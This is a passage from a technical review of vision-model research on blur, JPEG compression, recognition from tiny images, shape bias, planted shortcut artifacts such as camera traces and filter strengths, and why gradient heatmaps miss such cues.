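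Nayak and Friedland suggest that the CIFAR pictures, at 32 × 32 pixels and one or two kilobytes each, contain no excess data for JPEG to remove, so compression discards useful information. This is plausible because JPEG works in blocks 8 pixels wide. In a photograph 320 pixels wide, the slowest varying pattern in a block has 20 cycles per image width, so rounding mostly affects details of the object. In a 32-pixel picture, the same pattern has only 2 cycles per image width, so rounding affects the overall shape of a frog or lorry. If the encoder also halves the width and height of the colour channels, each keeps only 16 × 16 samples.

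These networks started from weights learned on ordinary photographs rather than from scratch, so some of their accuracy on the compressed pictures may come from that earlier training. This hardly matters for saving storage, but it does matter for working out what the compressed pictures contain.

### Training with blur to favour coarse form

Researchers can also train a network on blurred images to change what it relies on. The network then usually classifies blurred images more accurately, but it may still use fine detail in sharp ones. To show that training has changed what the network relies on, researchers have to test it on sharp images whose shape and texture match different classes, or weaken one of these cues and compare the losses in accuracy.

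Several researchers have trained classifiers on a schedule modeled on infant vision. Newborns see very little fine detail, and their acuity improves over the first years of life. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this blurry start helps the brain learn to combine information across large areas, though Katzhendler and Weinshall disputed their claim about face recognition. Achille and colleagues, in a study of "critical periods" in neural networks, argued instead that blur early in training does lasting damage.

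In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The first 13 used a blur of σ = 2 pixels, the next 27 mainly σ = 1 and the last 160 mainly sharp images. They report that this schedule reduced the average error on images with noise, weather effects and other corruptions by up to 8.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the reduction was up to 4.4%. They conclude that early blur isn't harmful overall.

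The word "mainly" matters, because blurred images never disappear from the training. When Raj and Gandhi first switched from blurred to sharp images, accuracy on blurred images fell sharply. They therefore kept returning to earlier levels of blur, choosing each level with probability

p_j = n_j / (n_1 + … + n_k),

where n_j is the number of passes assigned to level j and k is the current stage. In the last stage on CIFAR-10, this makes 6.5% of the images blurred at σ = 2, 13.5% at σ = 1 and 80% sharp. Over the whole run, 36% of the images are blurred.

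The steep fall suggests that the blurry start didn't teach the network a lasting reliance on coarse form, which should have kept it good at blurred images. Raj and Gandhi report that their schedule does better than mixing in blurred images at random, so order may still matter. But their test set includes several kinds of blur, such as motion blur. Training on Gaussian blur naturally helps a network tolerate these, so that tolerance doesn't show that the network uses coarser form on sharp images.

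Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, did test their networks on sharp images. They compiled measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and made the training images follow the same course in sharpness, colour and contrast. The contrast treatment applies a threshold to each image's frequency components, which removes the weak ones and leaves the strong ones. They then used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, like those in Geirhos's experiments, and calculated

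shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Adults score about 0.96. To see which part of the treatment mattered, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with different parts of it:

| Treatment during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur only | 0.41 |
| Blur and reduced colour | 0.44 |
| Reduced contrast sensitivity only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Blur alone hardly changed the network's preference. Most of the change came from the contrast treatment, which removes components below a threshold strength, somewhat as JPEG rounds small coefficients to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that this treatment had more effect because strong components carry the overall structure of objects while weak ones carry mostly texture. Blur removes components by frequency, so it weakens the bold edges of objects and leaves faint, slowly varying texture in place.

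When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the same levels of sharpness, colour and contrast, the network chose by shape less often than when it was trained in the natural order, so exposure to degraded images doesn't explain the whole result. The effect on accuracy depended on the strength of the treatment. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, one version raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

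Burgert and colleagues' objections to pictures with conflicting shape and texture apply here too, since a preference in a forced choice may not carry over to ordinary photographs. A second test, using scenes whose elements together form a large, simple shape, answers part of that objection. The ResNet-50 with the strongest treatment named the shape in 36% of these pictures, compared with 9% for the untreated one. The breakdown by treatment is less certain because each combination was trained only once, but the gap between 0.41 for blur and 0.73 for contrast is far wider than the usual chance variation between runs.

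## Recognition from very few pixels

A 32 × 32 image can show at most 16 cycles per image width, which is too coarse for fur or small lettering. If a person or a network can still name what is in the image, coarse form and colour are enough for that task. It is harder to infer from this how the same person or network handles a full-size photograph.

### How small a picture people can recognise

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman measured how far they could shrink a photograph before people stopped recognising the scene. They used 15 categories, such as kitchen, forest, highway and office, at five sizes from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels. Six people classified 585 colour images and six others did the same task in greyscale, all without a time limit. The researchers enlarged the small images with smooth interpolation, because visible square pixels make recognition harder.

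People's accuracy on colour images was only 7% lower at 32 × 32 pixels than at 256 × 256, although the smaller image has 1/64 of the pixels. Below 32 × 32, accuracy fell rapidly. In greyscale, people needed about 64 × 64 pixels. A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers and a 64 × 64 greyscale image contains 4,096, so Torralba and colleagues conclude that people need around 3,000 numbers either way. This estimate is loose because each size they tested was at least double the previous one. Colour probably helps because it varies slowly across sky, grass or sea, so shrinking the image preserves it well.

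Torralba and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reliably recognised faces at 16 × 16 pixels, fewer than they need for scenes. But a face that fills a 16-pixel-wide image is as many pixels wide as one that spans half of a 32-pixel-wide scene, so the thresholds for faces and scenes are closer than the image sizes suggest.

People can also find objects inside tiny scenes. Four volunteers looked at colour photographs whose shorter side was 32 pixels and judged whether each contained a car. They missed about 10% of the cars but clearly outperformed the best algorithms from a 2006 competition, which had the full-resolution photographs. Those algorithms are much weaker than current networks. *How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) reports that people could name four or five of the objects in a 32-pixel colour scene with 80% accuracy.

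Some of those objects were only a few pixels across. *How many pixels make an object* (2011), a blog post about the study, describes a sink that one observer labelled correctly although it covered only about 8 × 4 pixels. When Torralba and colleagues cut the smallest correctly named objects out of their scenes, the objects became unidentifiable, so the viewers must have been relying almost entirely on context. The observer who labelled the sink had probably recognised a bathroom and knew where sinks go.

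### Pretrained models on shrunken photographs

Networks can also learn to classify very small pictures. Touvron and colleagues, for example, trained a ResNet-50 at 64 pixels. Downsampled ImageNet provides the ImageNet photographs at 16, 32 and 64 pixels for such training. A network's accuracy after this training measures how much information about the class is available in the small pictures.

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models trained on ordinary pictures. It covered 66 vision-language models from ten families, including CLIP. Each model had learned from between 4 million and 10 billion captioned pictures. The models convert both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar. To classify a photograph, a model compares its list with the list for a sentence describing each class, such as "a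 photo of a beagle", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the test's own classes.

Pathak and colleagues shrank the photographs in 15 datasets to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels and then enlarged them to each model's usual input size. The objects therefore kept their size, which removes the main confound in tests that leave the pictures small. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 datasets for two models, each with about 150 million parameters.

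| Picture shrunk to | Finest pattern it can show (cycles per image width) | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shrunk (224) | 112 | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| 128 | 64 | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| 64 | 32 | 65.2% | 62.9% |
| 32 | 16 | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| 16 | 8 | 28.1% | 23.4% |

EVA-CLIP keeps 94% of its accuracy on images 64 pixels wide, 77% at 32 pixels and 40% at 16. An image 64 pixels wide can't hold detail finer than 32 cycles per image width, so the model doesn't need finer detail for most of the photographs it classifies correctly. It also does surprisingly well on some narrow categories, such as pet breeds, where colour and build are evidently informative. On Oxford Pets, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog, it identified the breed correctly in 82.5% of the 32-pixel pictures and 51.8% of the 16-pixel ones, compared with 2.7% for random guessing.

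Larger models kept more of their accuracy on average, but the design mattered at least as much. Among the CLIP models, which were all trained on the same images, a convolutional network with 623 million parameters kept an average of 12% of its accuracy at 16 pixels, while transformers with 150 million and 428 million parameters kept 21% and 26%. Ji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about convolutional networks and transformers using compressed lung slides, but they tested only one transformer.

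The amount of training data predicted tolerance only weakly. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pictures, did worse than several models trained on far fewer, and models trained on the DataComp-1B collection generally beat those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pictures. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than its quantity, but they didn't measure quality and acknowledge that they did not analyse the collections in detail. DataComp-1B's advantage could come from its mix of subjects or the number of small, blurry pictures in it.

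### Scoring models that are close to guessing

The percentages in the last comparison are averages of normalised accuracy, which Pathak and colleagues call relative robustness, γ. They point out that it can make a bad model look robust. A version of ALBEF trained on 4 million pictures scored 2.7% on a dataset of 100 types of aircraft, where guessing gets 1%. At 16 pixels it scored 1.0%, no better than guessing, yet its relative robustness of 1.0/2.7 = 0.37 was among the highest for that dataset.

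They therefore multiply γ by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the model was already close to chance on the originals:

Γ = γ · (1 − exp(−200 · E²)),

where E is the accuracy on the original pictures minus the accuracy of guessing. For ALBEF, E = 0.027 − 0.010 = 0.017, so the factor is 1 − exp(−0.058) = 0.056, and Γ = 0.37 × 0.056 = 0.021. A model with 70% accuracy on the same dataset would have a factor of practically 1, and its score would not change.

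The correction depends only on accuracy at full size, so it doesn't account for models that fall to chance when the images are shrunk. The same ALBEF model scored 19.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures with 10 classes, and 7.7% after the pictures were shrunk to 16 pixels. That is below the 10% expected from guessing, yet Γ is 0.33. The chance-corrected accuracy that Burgert and colleagues use would be 0 for the aircraft and slightly negative for the satellite pictures. This measure is noisy when a model starts close to chance, because it divides by a very small number, but guessing doesn't raise it.

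Averaging over datasets also underrepresents the unusual ones. The ranking of the 66 models by average robustness had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking on ImageNet, but only 0.26 with their ranking on EuroSAT. Pathak and colleagues searched for weights that would represent the unusual datasets better, which raised the EuroSAT correlation to 0.49. With these weights and the corrected scores, the larger CLIP transformer does slightly worse at 16 pixels than the smaller one (18.2 against 19.9), so the advantage of size in their results is less secure there than it appears from the simple averages.

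### What the models get wrong

Pathak and colleagues describe many of the mistakes on shrunken pictures as semantically reasonable. Their examples include confusing vultures with bald eagles and bubbles with balloons and, at the smallest sizes, oranges with bananas and churches with volcanoes. Churches and volcanoes have little in common in meaning, but both can appear as a pointed shape against the sky. These errors are consistent with a model that still responds to coarse shape and colour. However, Pathak and colleagues selected these examples and don't report how often such errors occur.

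Models lose some accuracy on very small pictures because they are unfamiliar with them. Pathak and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and added small sets of trainable numbers to the patch tokens at each layer. They trained these additions to make the model's output for a shrunken picture resemble its output for the sharp original, using AI-generated pictures from 7,000 captions and none from the 15 test datasets. At 16 pixels, average accuracy rose from 28.1% to 31.3% for EVA-CLIP and from 23.4% to 30.2% for MetaCLIP. The test pictures had not changed, so the unmodified models had been failing to use some of the information in them.

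When Pathak and colleagues passed the 16-pixel pictures through networks that enlarge images and fill in plausible detail, EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell from 25.0% (measured in a slightly different setup) to between 8.8% and 20.9%. Ehrlich and colleagues had more success using a repair network on JPEG pictures, perhaps because compression preserves much more of the original image.

### Pictures that models read only after shrinking

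Removing detail can also make a model succeed. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) generated 112 pictures that each hide a large word or object in an ordinary scene, such as a city street. The broad pattern of light and dark forms the word or object, while the fine detail belongs to the scene. A person can often see the hidden content by squinting or stepping back.

Li and colleagues used pictures containing hidden words or objects to test eleven vision-language models that answer questions in words, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked directly about the hidden content in the full-size pictures, no model found more than 5.36% of the words or of the objects, and most found none. Telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast barely helped. After Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored between 91% and 100%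 on both words and objects.

The size of this improvement is doubtful. If a model missed the hidden content, Li and colleagues asked a follow-up question that named it, such as whether the picture contained a cat silhouette. Their description suggests that they did this for the shrunken pictures too. The test included no pictures without hidden content, which could have shown whether a model was simply agreeing. They also chose the range of sizes from trials on a single picture, which had the words "New York" hidden in it.

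Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, repeated the test with newer models on the 56 pictures with hidden text. At full size, the models read between 1.8% and 5.4% of them, much as before. Shrinking the pictures to an eighth of their width and height helped, as in the earlier study, but the models still read only between 12.5% and 33.9%. Two people who were allowed to squint read an average of 35.7%, so scores above 90% are probably partly due to the hints or the choice of scale.

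Peng and colleagues also assembled a more legible test from 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, that had passed through a content-moderation system. People had hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans in the pictures to get past automatic review. The test is scored with ANLS, which compares the model's transcription with the correct one character by character and gives 100 when they match. Six human readers scored 98.6.

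| Model | Original picture | Shrunk to 1/8 | Shrunk to 40 × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Newer and larger models haven't solved the problem. But shrinking the pictures did little for two of the five models, and the low scores reflect different failures. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on 947 of the original pictures, and for 561 of those it replied that it could not read the text or view the image. Claude Opus 5 more often returned an empty answer. The script also matters, since Claude matched Qwen3.5-9B on Latin letters but did much worse on Chinese characters.

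### Fine detail, image tokens or attention

There are several possible reasons why shrinking the picture helps. The scene's fine detail may interfere with the hidden letters, a large picture may produce so many tokens that the network's attention spreads too thinly over them, or the network may fail to pick out the patches that contain the letters. Li and colleagues favour a combination of these. They counted about 1,000 nearly identical tokens for a large picture and about 10 for a small one, and argue that the repetition hides the text. That count is weak evidence, because many models produce fewer tokens of every kind from a smaller picture.

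Peng and colleagues tried to separate the causes using Qwen3.5-9B without retraining it. Blurring the pictures at full size, which removes fine detail but keeps the median number of tokens at 400, raised the score from 26.4 to 39.3. Reducing the input to 64 tokens gave 29.2, and adding a stronger blur at 64 tokens gave 67.0. Interference from fine detail is therefore a large part of the problem. Fewer tokens may also help, but the experiment can't isolate their effect because reducing the tokens also changed which frequencies remained in the picture.

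Qwen3.5-9B's software enlarges both shrunken versions in the table to about 256 × 256 pixels, or 64 tokens, before the network receives them, so they differ mainly in how much fine detail they retain. The model scored 30 points higher on the 40 × 40 version, which retains less.

In a further test, the model received both the original picture and a copy at an eighth of the size. Its score rose from 26.5 to 59.0 even though it had more tokens to process, so a long list of tokens can't be enough on its own to prevent reading. Raising local contrast without removing detail left the score almost unchanged, at 25.9, so low contrast is unlikely to be the main cause of the low score.

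To test how much information about the text the network retains, Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the patch values at five layers of the image encoder, the part that turns patches into tokens for the language model. The best results came from a middle layer, where the classifiers detected whether a picture contained hidden text with an AUC of 0.98. Identifying a particular character was harder, with a best AUC of 0.72 for Chinese and 0.61 for Latin letters. Results improved when the classifiers used only patches from the text region, and improved further when they used only patches on the strokes themselves. The encoder therefore retains some information about the text, but it is faint and mixed with the rest of the picture. The model merges neighbouring patches into single tokens before passing them on, but this changed the AUC by at most 0.018, so merging does not explain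 the difficulty.

Retraining suggests that most of the difficulty arises in how the image encoder represents the picture. Peng and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a teacher and a student. The teacher stayed frozen and received the original picture, a shrunken version and the correct transcription. The student received only the original picture. As the student generated its answer, training adjusted it at every step to match the teacher's probabilities for the next piece of text. The student's score rose from 26.5 to 88.6, compared with 72.5 after ordinary training on correct transcriptions. The score reached only 29.3 when Peng and colleagues trained just the language model, but 71.1 when they trained just the image encoder.

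The remedy slightly lowered the model's scores on ordinary document reading, and it depends on a capable teacher. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B's score from 12.1 to 73.4, but the smaller Ministral 3-3B reached only 12.5 with it, compared with 48.1 after ordinary training. Ministral's teacher often wrote something other than the correct transcription it was given, such as a description of a book.

### Success on small pictures and reliance at full size

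Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.6 when given only a 40 × 40 picture and 26.5 when given the original, which contains the same coarse pattern along with finer detail. A model can therefore use a coarse cue when it appears alone and largely miss it when fine detail surrounds it. To test whether a classifier uses coarse form at full size, a researcher would have to change that form in full-size pictures while leaving the fine detail in place, and check whether the classifier's answers change accordingly.

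The coarse cue may also lie outside the object. If a network labels a 32-pixel picture "boat", it may be responding to a dark shape on the water or just to the water, much as people inferred the sink from the bathroom. Testing two more shrunken versions of each photograph, one with the boat on a plain background and one with the boat painted out, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the network still outputs "boat" when the boat is gone, its success at 32 pixels is weak evidence that it recognizes boats. Even a cue within the subject can be very general, such as the body build that may explain race prediction from 4 × 4 chest X-rays.

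## Planting blur and camera differences in the training data

When a network labels an ordinary photograph "boat", a researcher can't be sure whether it is using the boat or the water, and so can't check whether a test of reliance gives the right result. The researcher can instead plant a known cue by adding an artifact, such as a slight blur, to the training pictures of one class only, then training a network on the full set. After confirming that the network uses the artifact, the researcher can check which other tests detect it in the same network.

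### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this design to test heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation on three datasets. The first has 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five stages of bone age from infancy to after puberty. The second has 5,778 training X-rays of knees, sorted into five grades of arthritis. The third has photographs of ten dog breeds.

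In each dataset, they tied a signal to a single class. The signal was a text tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a Gaussian blur of the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on every pre-puberty image. They trained a six-layer network and a ResNet-50, repeating each run five times from different random starting points.

To confirm that a network used the signal, they calculated its *spurious score*. They took clean pictures that the network did not assign to class j, the class tied to the signal, and added the signal to them. The score is the share of these pictures that the network then assigned to class j:

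score = P( f(A(x)) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

where f(x) is the network's answer for a clean picture x, and A(x) is the same picture with the artifact added. Adebayo and colleagues classed a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These thresholds leave out networks that use an artifact only some of the time, which may be the more common case in practice.

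They then made heatmaps with four methods based on gradients, which measure how much the score for a class changes when a pixel changes slightly. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images, and they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods.

| Dataset | Tag, reliant network | Tag, normal network | Blur, reliant network |
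|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

Heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag or blur matched the ideal moderately or well for the tag (0.47 to 0.88) but only weakly for blur (0.13 to 0.35). Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 with the reliant networks and 0.76 with the normal ones, so a bright tag on the heatmap is poor evidence that a network uses the tag.

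The gap between tag and blur may come partly from the measure. The ideal heatmap for a small tag is almost entirely dark, so any mostly dark heatmap resembles it, while the ideal heatmap for a blurred background is bright over a large area. The appendix also contains a conflicting table, with values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur comparison on hand X-rays. The low values match the main text, where Adebayo and colleagues write that all the methods struggled to indicate reliance on blur.

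Concept-based explanations also missed the blur. One such method, TCAV, starts from a set of pictures that share a concept chosen by the user, such as a tag or a part of the hand. It finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these pictures from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV distinguished networks that relied on the tag or the stripes from normal ones, but it did not do so for blur, even when the user supplied blur as a concept. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

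A method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a network's answer did respond to blur. For every planted signal, when the test picture contained the signal, the most influential training pictures contained it more often if the network relied on it. But to find the blur this way, the user has to start from a picture with a blurred background and then notice that the top-ranked pictures also have blurred backgrounds.

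Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the classifier might depend on a planted signal. Without the warning, the median rating for a classifier that did depend on one was 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 with none, so explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for people who saw TCAV results and stayed at 3 for those who saw heatmaps. The published medians don't separate blur from the visible signals, so they don't show how people would respond to blur alone.

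### Why heatmaps miss blur and compression

A heatmap shows where changes to the picture affect the network's answer, but blur and compression affect how a region looks. If a heatmap highlights the grass behind a dog, the network may be using the grass's colour, texture or sharpness, and the heatmap would look much the same in each case.

Even a perfectly accurate gradient heatmap can have this problem. Take a row of six pixels with a sharp edge in the middle: 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100. Suppose one network detects an edge at that exact place by subtracting the third pixel from the fourth. Another measures sharpness anywhere in the row by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In both networks, a slight change to the third or fourth pixel changes the output, while a slight change to any other pixel has practically no effect. The two heatmaps are identical after rescaling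 to the same brightness. But if the edge moves one pixel to the left, the first network's output falls from 100 to 0, while the second's stays at 10,000.

Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background, so there was a known region that a correct heatmap should highlight. When an artifact covers the whole picture, it is hard to say what the correct heatmap would be. A map that highlights every affected pixel would be uniformly bright and uninformative. A gradient map might instead highlight edges and texture, because blur changes those most and leaves plain areas unchanged. In a photograph of a cat, those are the outline and the fur, which a viewer would also expect to see highlighted if the network recognised cats properly.

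JPEG compression leaves a more distinctive trace, a grid of block edges every 8 pixels, but many heatmaps are too coarse to show it. Some common heatmap methods enlarge the network's final feature maps, and in a ResNet-50 each cell of those maps covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 16 JPEG blocks.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues also modified datasets so that they knew which features a network should be using. Adebayo and colleagues report that these tests covered visible and non-visible artifacts, and that heatmap methods were not effective for the non-visible ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general limit for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients, one of the four in the table above. A positive score from these methods doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature raises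 the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the feature has no effect.

### Adding the artifact to clean pictures

The spurious score avoids these problems because researchers compute it by changing the picture and counting the network's answers. They can run the same test on a network whose training data they did not alter, provided they have chosen an artifact to test for.

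Suppose two networks classify 200 clean hand X-rays, and each assigns 40 of them to pre-puberty. A researcher blurs the backgrounds of the remaining 160 and runs them again:

| Answer after blurring | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-puberty | 144 | 12 |
| Changed to some other class | 6 | 20 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 128 |

Network A has a spurious score of 144/160 = 0.90, so it treats a blurred background as a sign of pre-puberty. Network B scores 12/160 = 0.075. Blur changed 32 of its predictions, perhaps by softening the edges of the fingers, but the new predictions are spread over several classes. A degradation curve would show both networks losing accuracy but would not show this difference.

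Network A might also answer "pre-puberty" for anything unfamiliar. To check, the researcher could add a different artifact, such as noise, to the same 160 X-rays. If noise also changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for about 140 of them, the effect isn't specific to blur. As another control, the researcher could run the blurred X-rays through a network trained without the planted blur.

The test works best when the suspected class is the blurrier or more compressed one, because a researcher can degrade a clean picture but can't restore a degraded one. If a network instead uses sharpness as a sign of a class, the researcher can only blur pictures of that class and see whether the network stops predicting it. That result is harder to interpret, since the blur also removes real detail.

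Like TCAV, the test can only detect artifacts that researchers think to try. This is a minor limitation for blur, resolution and compression, because researchers can apply each one at several strengths and check whether the classifier's predictions concentrate in one class.

### Cameras tied to the label

Planted artifacts can also come from real equipment. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell which of two manufacturers made a shampoo bottle, using 3,090 photographs of batch codes printed on the undersides of bottles. The manufacturers use different printers, but even trained experts find the differences in the printed codes hard to see. Four people photographed equal numbers of bottles from each manufacturer with each of five phones, in one room under controlled lighting.

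Jackson and colleagues then created a link between camera and label by leaving photographs out. In the "tied" training set, all photographs of the first manufacturer's bottles came from an iPhone or a Samsung phone, and all photographs of the second's came from a Huawei or a Redmi. A control set used only the iPhone and the Samsung, and the test set used all five phones, with no link between phone and manufacturer in either set.

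| Network | Input width (pixels) | All phones, no link | Two phones, no link | Phones tied to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 1,024 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 1,024 | 96.9% | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 1,024 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 51.8% |
| VGG16 | 224 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 55.6% |
| AlexNet | 224 | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.3% |

With two manufacturers, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The control set shows that the networks did not fail simply because they had seen too few phones. The tied ResNet-34's answers also depended on the camera. It assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second. On pictures from the fifth phone, a Vivo, it gave both answers and was right 54% of the time.

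To find out which traces identify a camera, Jackson and colleagues trained more networks to identify which phone took a picture. A ResNet-34 was 99.2% accurate even when they randomly changed the colours, brightness and contrast of the training pictures, so a simple colour difference cannot be the only cue. InceptionV3 was still 94.8% accurate when given random crops of only 32 × 32 pixels, against 20% for guessing, so small patches contain enough information. A ResNet-34 trained on the left halves of the pictures was 99.2% accurate on the right halves. The fixed noise pattern of a camera's sensor is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it varies across the sensor.

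By elimination, Jackson and colleagues consider the phones' own image processing, such as sharpening and compression, the most likely source of the camera's trace, though not conclusively. These experiments measure how much of that trace is available to a classifier, not whether the bottle classifiers relied on it. AlexNet and VGG16 did slightly better than the others on the tied data, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to the fine detail lost when the input is shrunk to 224 pixels. But the same two designs could identify the phone with 94.5% and 97.4% accuracy from pictures of that size, so much of the trace survived the shrinking.

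In one experiment, Jackson and colleagues examined the bottle classifiers themselves by calculating tiny changes to a picture that would flip a network's answer. For a network trained without the link, the changes clustered around the batch code and other visible features of the bottle. For the tied network, they formed pink and green bands in plain areas. These patterns show what kind of change affects the answer as well as where, but the bands would be harder to interpret without the unbiased network for comparison. A more direct test of fine detail would have been to blur or recompress the test pictures and check whether the tied network's answers still followed the phone.

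Links like this also arise unplanned, for example between hospitals' scanners or between the file formats of real and AI-generated pictures.

### Two strengths of blur in chest X-rays

When researchers create a link by leaving pictures out, the biased and unbiased networks learn from different pictures. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* by changing only how they processed the images. They had X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and trained a DenseNet-121 to detect heart failure. The strength of a Gaussian filter matched the diagnosis exactly in the biased training set and was unrelated to it in the unbiased training set and the test set.

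They first measured how well a network could be trained to tell two filter strengths apart, then chose an easy, a moderate and a difficult pair.

| Pair | Standard deviations | AUC for telling the filters apart | AUC for heart failure, biased training | AUC for heart failure, unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
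| Difficult | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With the easy and moderate pairs, the biased networks could barely detect heart failure once the filter no longer matched the diagnosis. The training patients and their diagnoses were the same in both conditions, so the filter must have caused the drop. Jabbour and colleagues also report how well the biased networks' heart-failure scores predict an image's filter, which would be more direct evidence. But those three AUCs and their confidence intervals are identical to those in another row of heart-failure results, which looks like a copying error.

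The planted difference may also not be pure blur. Jabbour and colleagues don't give units for the standard deviations. If they are pixels, a standard filter with σ = 0.2 gives a neighbouring pixel about four millionths of the weight of the central one, and a filter with σ = 0.1 gives it even less. Both filters would leave an X-ray practically unchanged, and no network could tell the results apart with an AUC of 0.85. Either the unit is something else or the software changed another property, such as brightness, which a filter with unscaled weights would change. The experiment still shows that a network can learn a small processing difference instead of a disease, but it can't show how little blur is enough for this to happen.

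Jabbour and colleagues partly prevented the problem. They trained a network on large public X-ray collections and then to detect pneumonia, with no link between filter and diagnosis. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the biased heart-failure data. The AUC rose to 0.69 for the easy pair, 0.74 for the moderate one and 0.82 for the difficult one. The last layer could only combine features that the network had already learned, and filter strength had been of little use for detecting pneumonia.

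### Classes with their own frequencies

Camera traces and filter differences mostly affect fine detail, which might suggest that networks are especially prone to using high frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested this on synthetic 32-pixel images with chosen frequencies. They divided the frequencies into four bands and made four datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class contained a single band, two contained only the other three bands, and one contained all four. The single band was the lowest in one dataset, the highest in another and one of the middle bands in the other two.

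In all four datasets, a ResNet-18 learned the class with the single band first, even when that was the highest-frequency band. The learning order in these classification tasks depended on which frequencies best separated the classes, whereas earlier research had found that networks predicting continuous values learn low frequencies first.

Wang and colleagues then removed two bands from the test images without retraining. In one case, they kept only the lowest and highest bands. Accuracy on the class with all four bands rose by 1 point, so the network did not need the two middle bands to recognise it. Accuracy on one of the classes with three bands fell by 47 points, mostly because the network now assigned its images to the class with all four. A network can rely on a band for one class and not for another, which average accuracy over all classes would hide.

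They looked for similar behaviour on ten classes of ImageNet photographs in which they had planted nothing. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time, measured how much worse the network did, and then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. With only the zebra frequencies left, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras. It also labelled 11.8% of the other pictures "zebra", up from 0.2% before the filtering. This resembles the test of adding an artifact to clean pictures, because the filtering leaves photographs of other things with only the frequencies associated with zebras.

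Wang and colleagues conclude that the network uses these frequencies as a shortcut. But pictures with 95% of their frequencies missing look very strange, and "zebra" may partly be a default answer. Keeping a random 5% of frequencies would be a useful control. Their results also show that such shortcuts need not be texture. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures with altered textures, which pushes a network to rely more on shape. It recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their most important 5% of frequencies, but it also labelled 55% of the other pictures "Siamese cat".

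### Planted patterns that JPEG or greyscale removes

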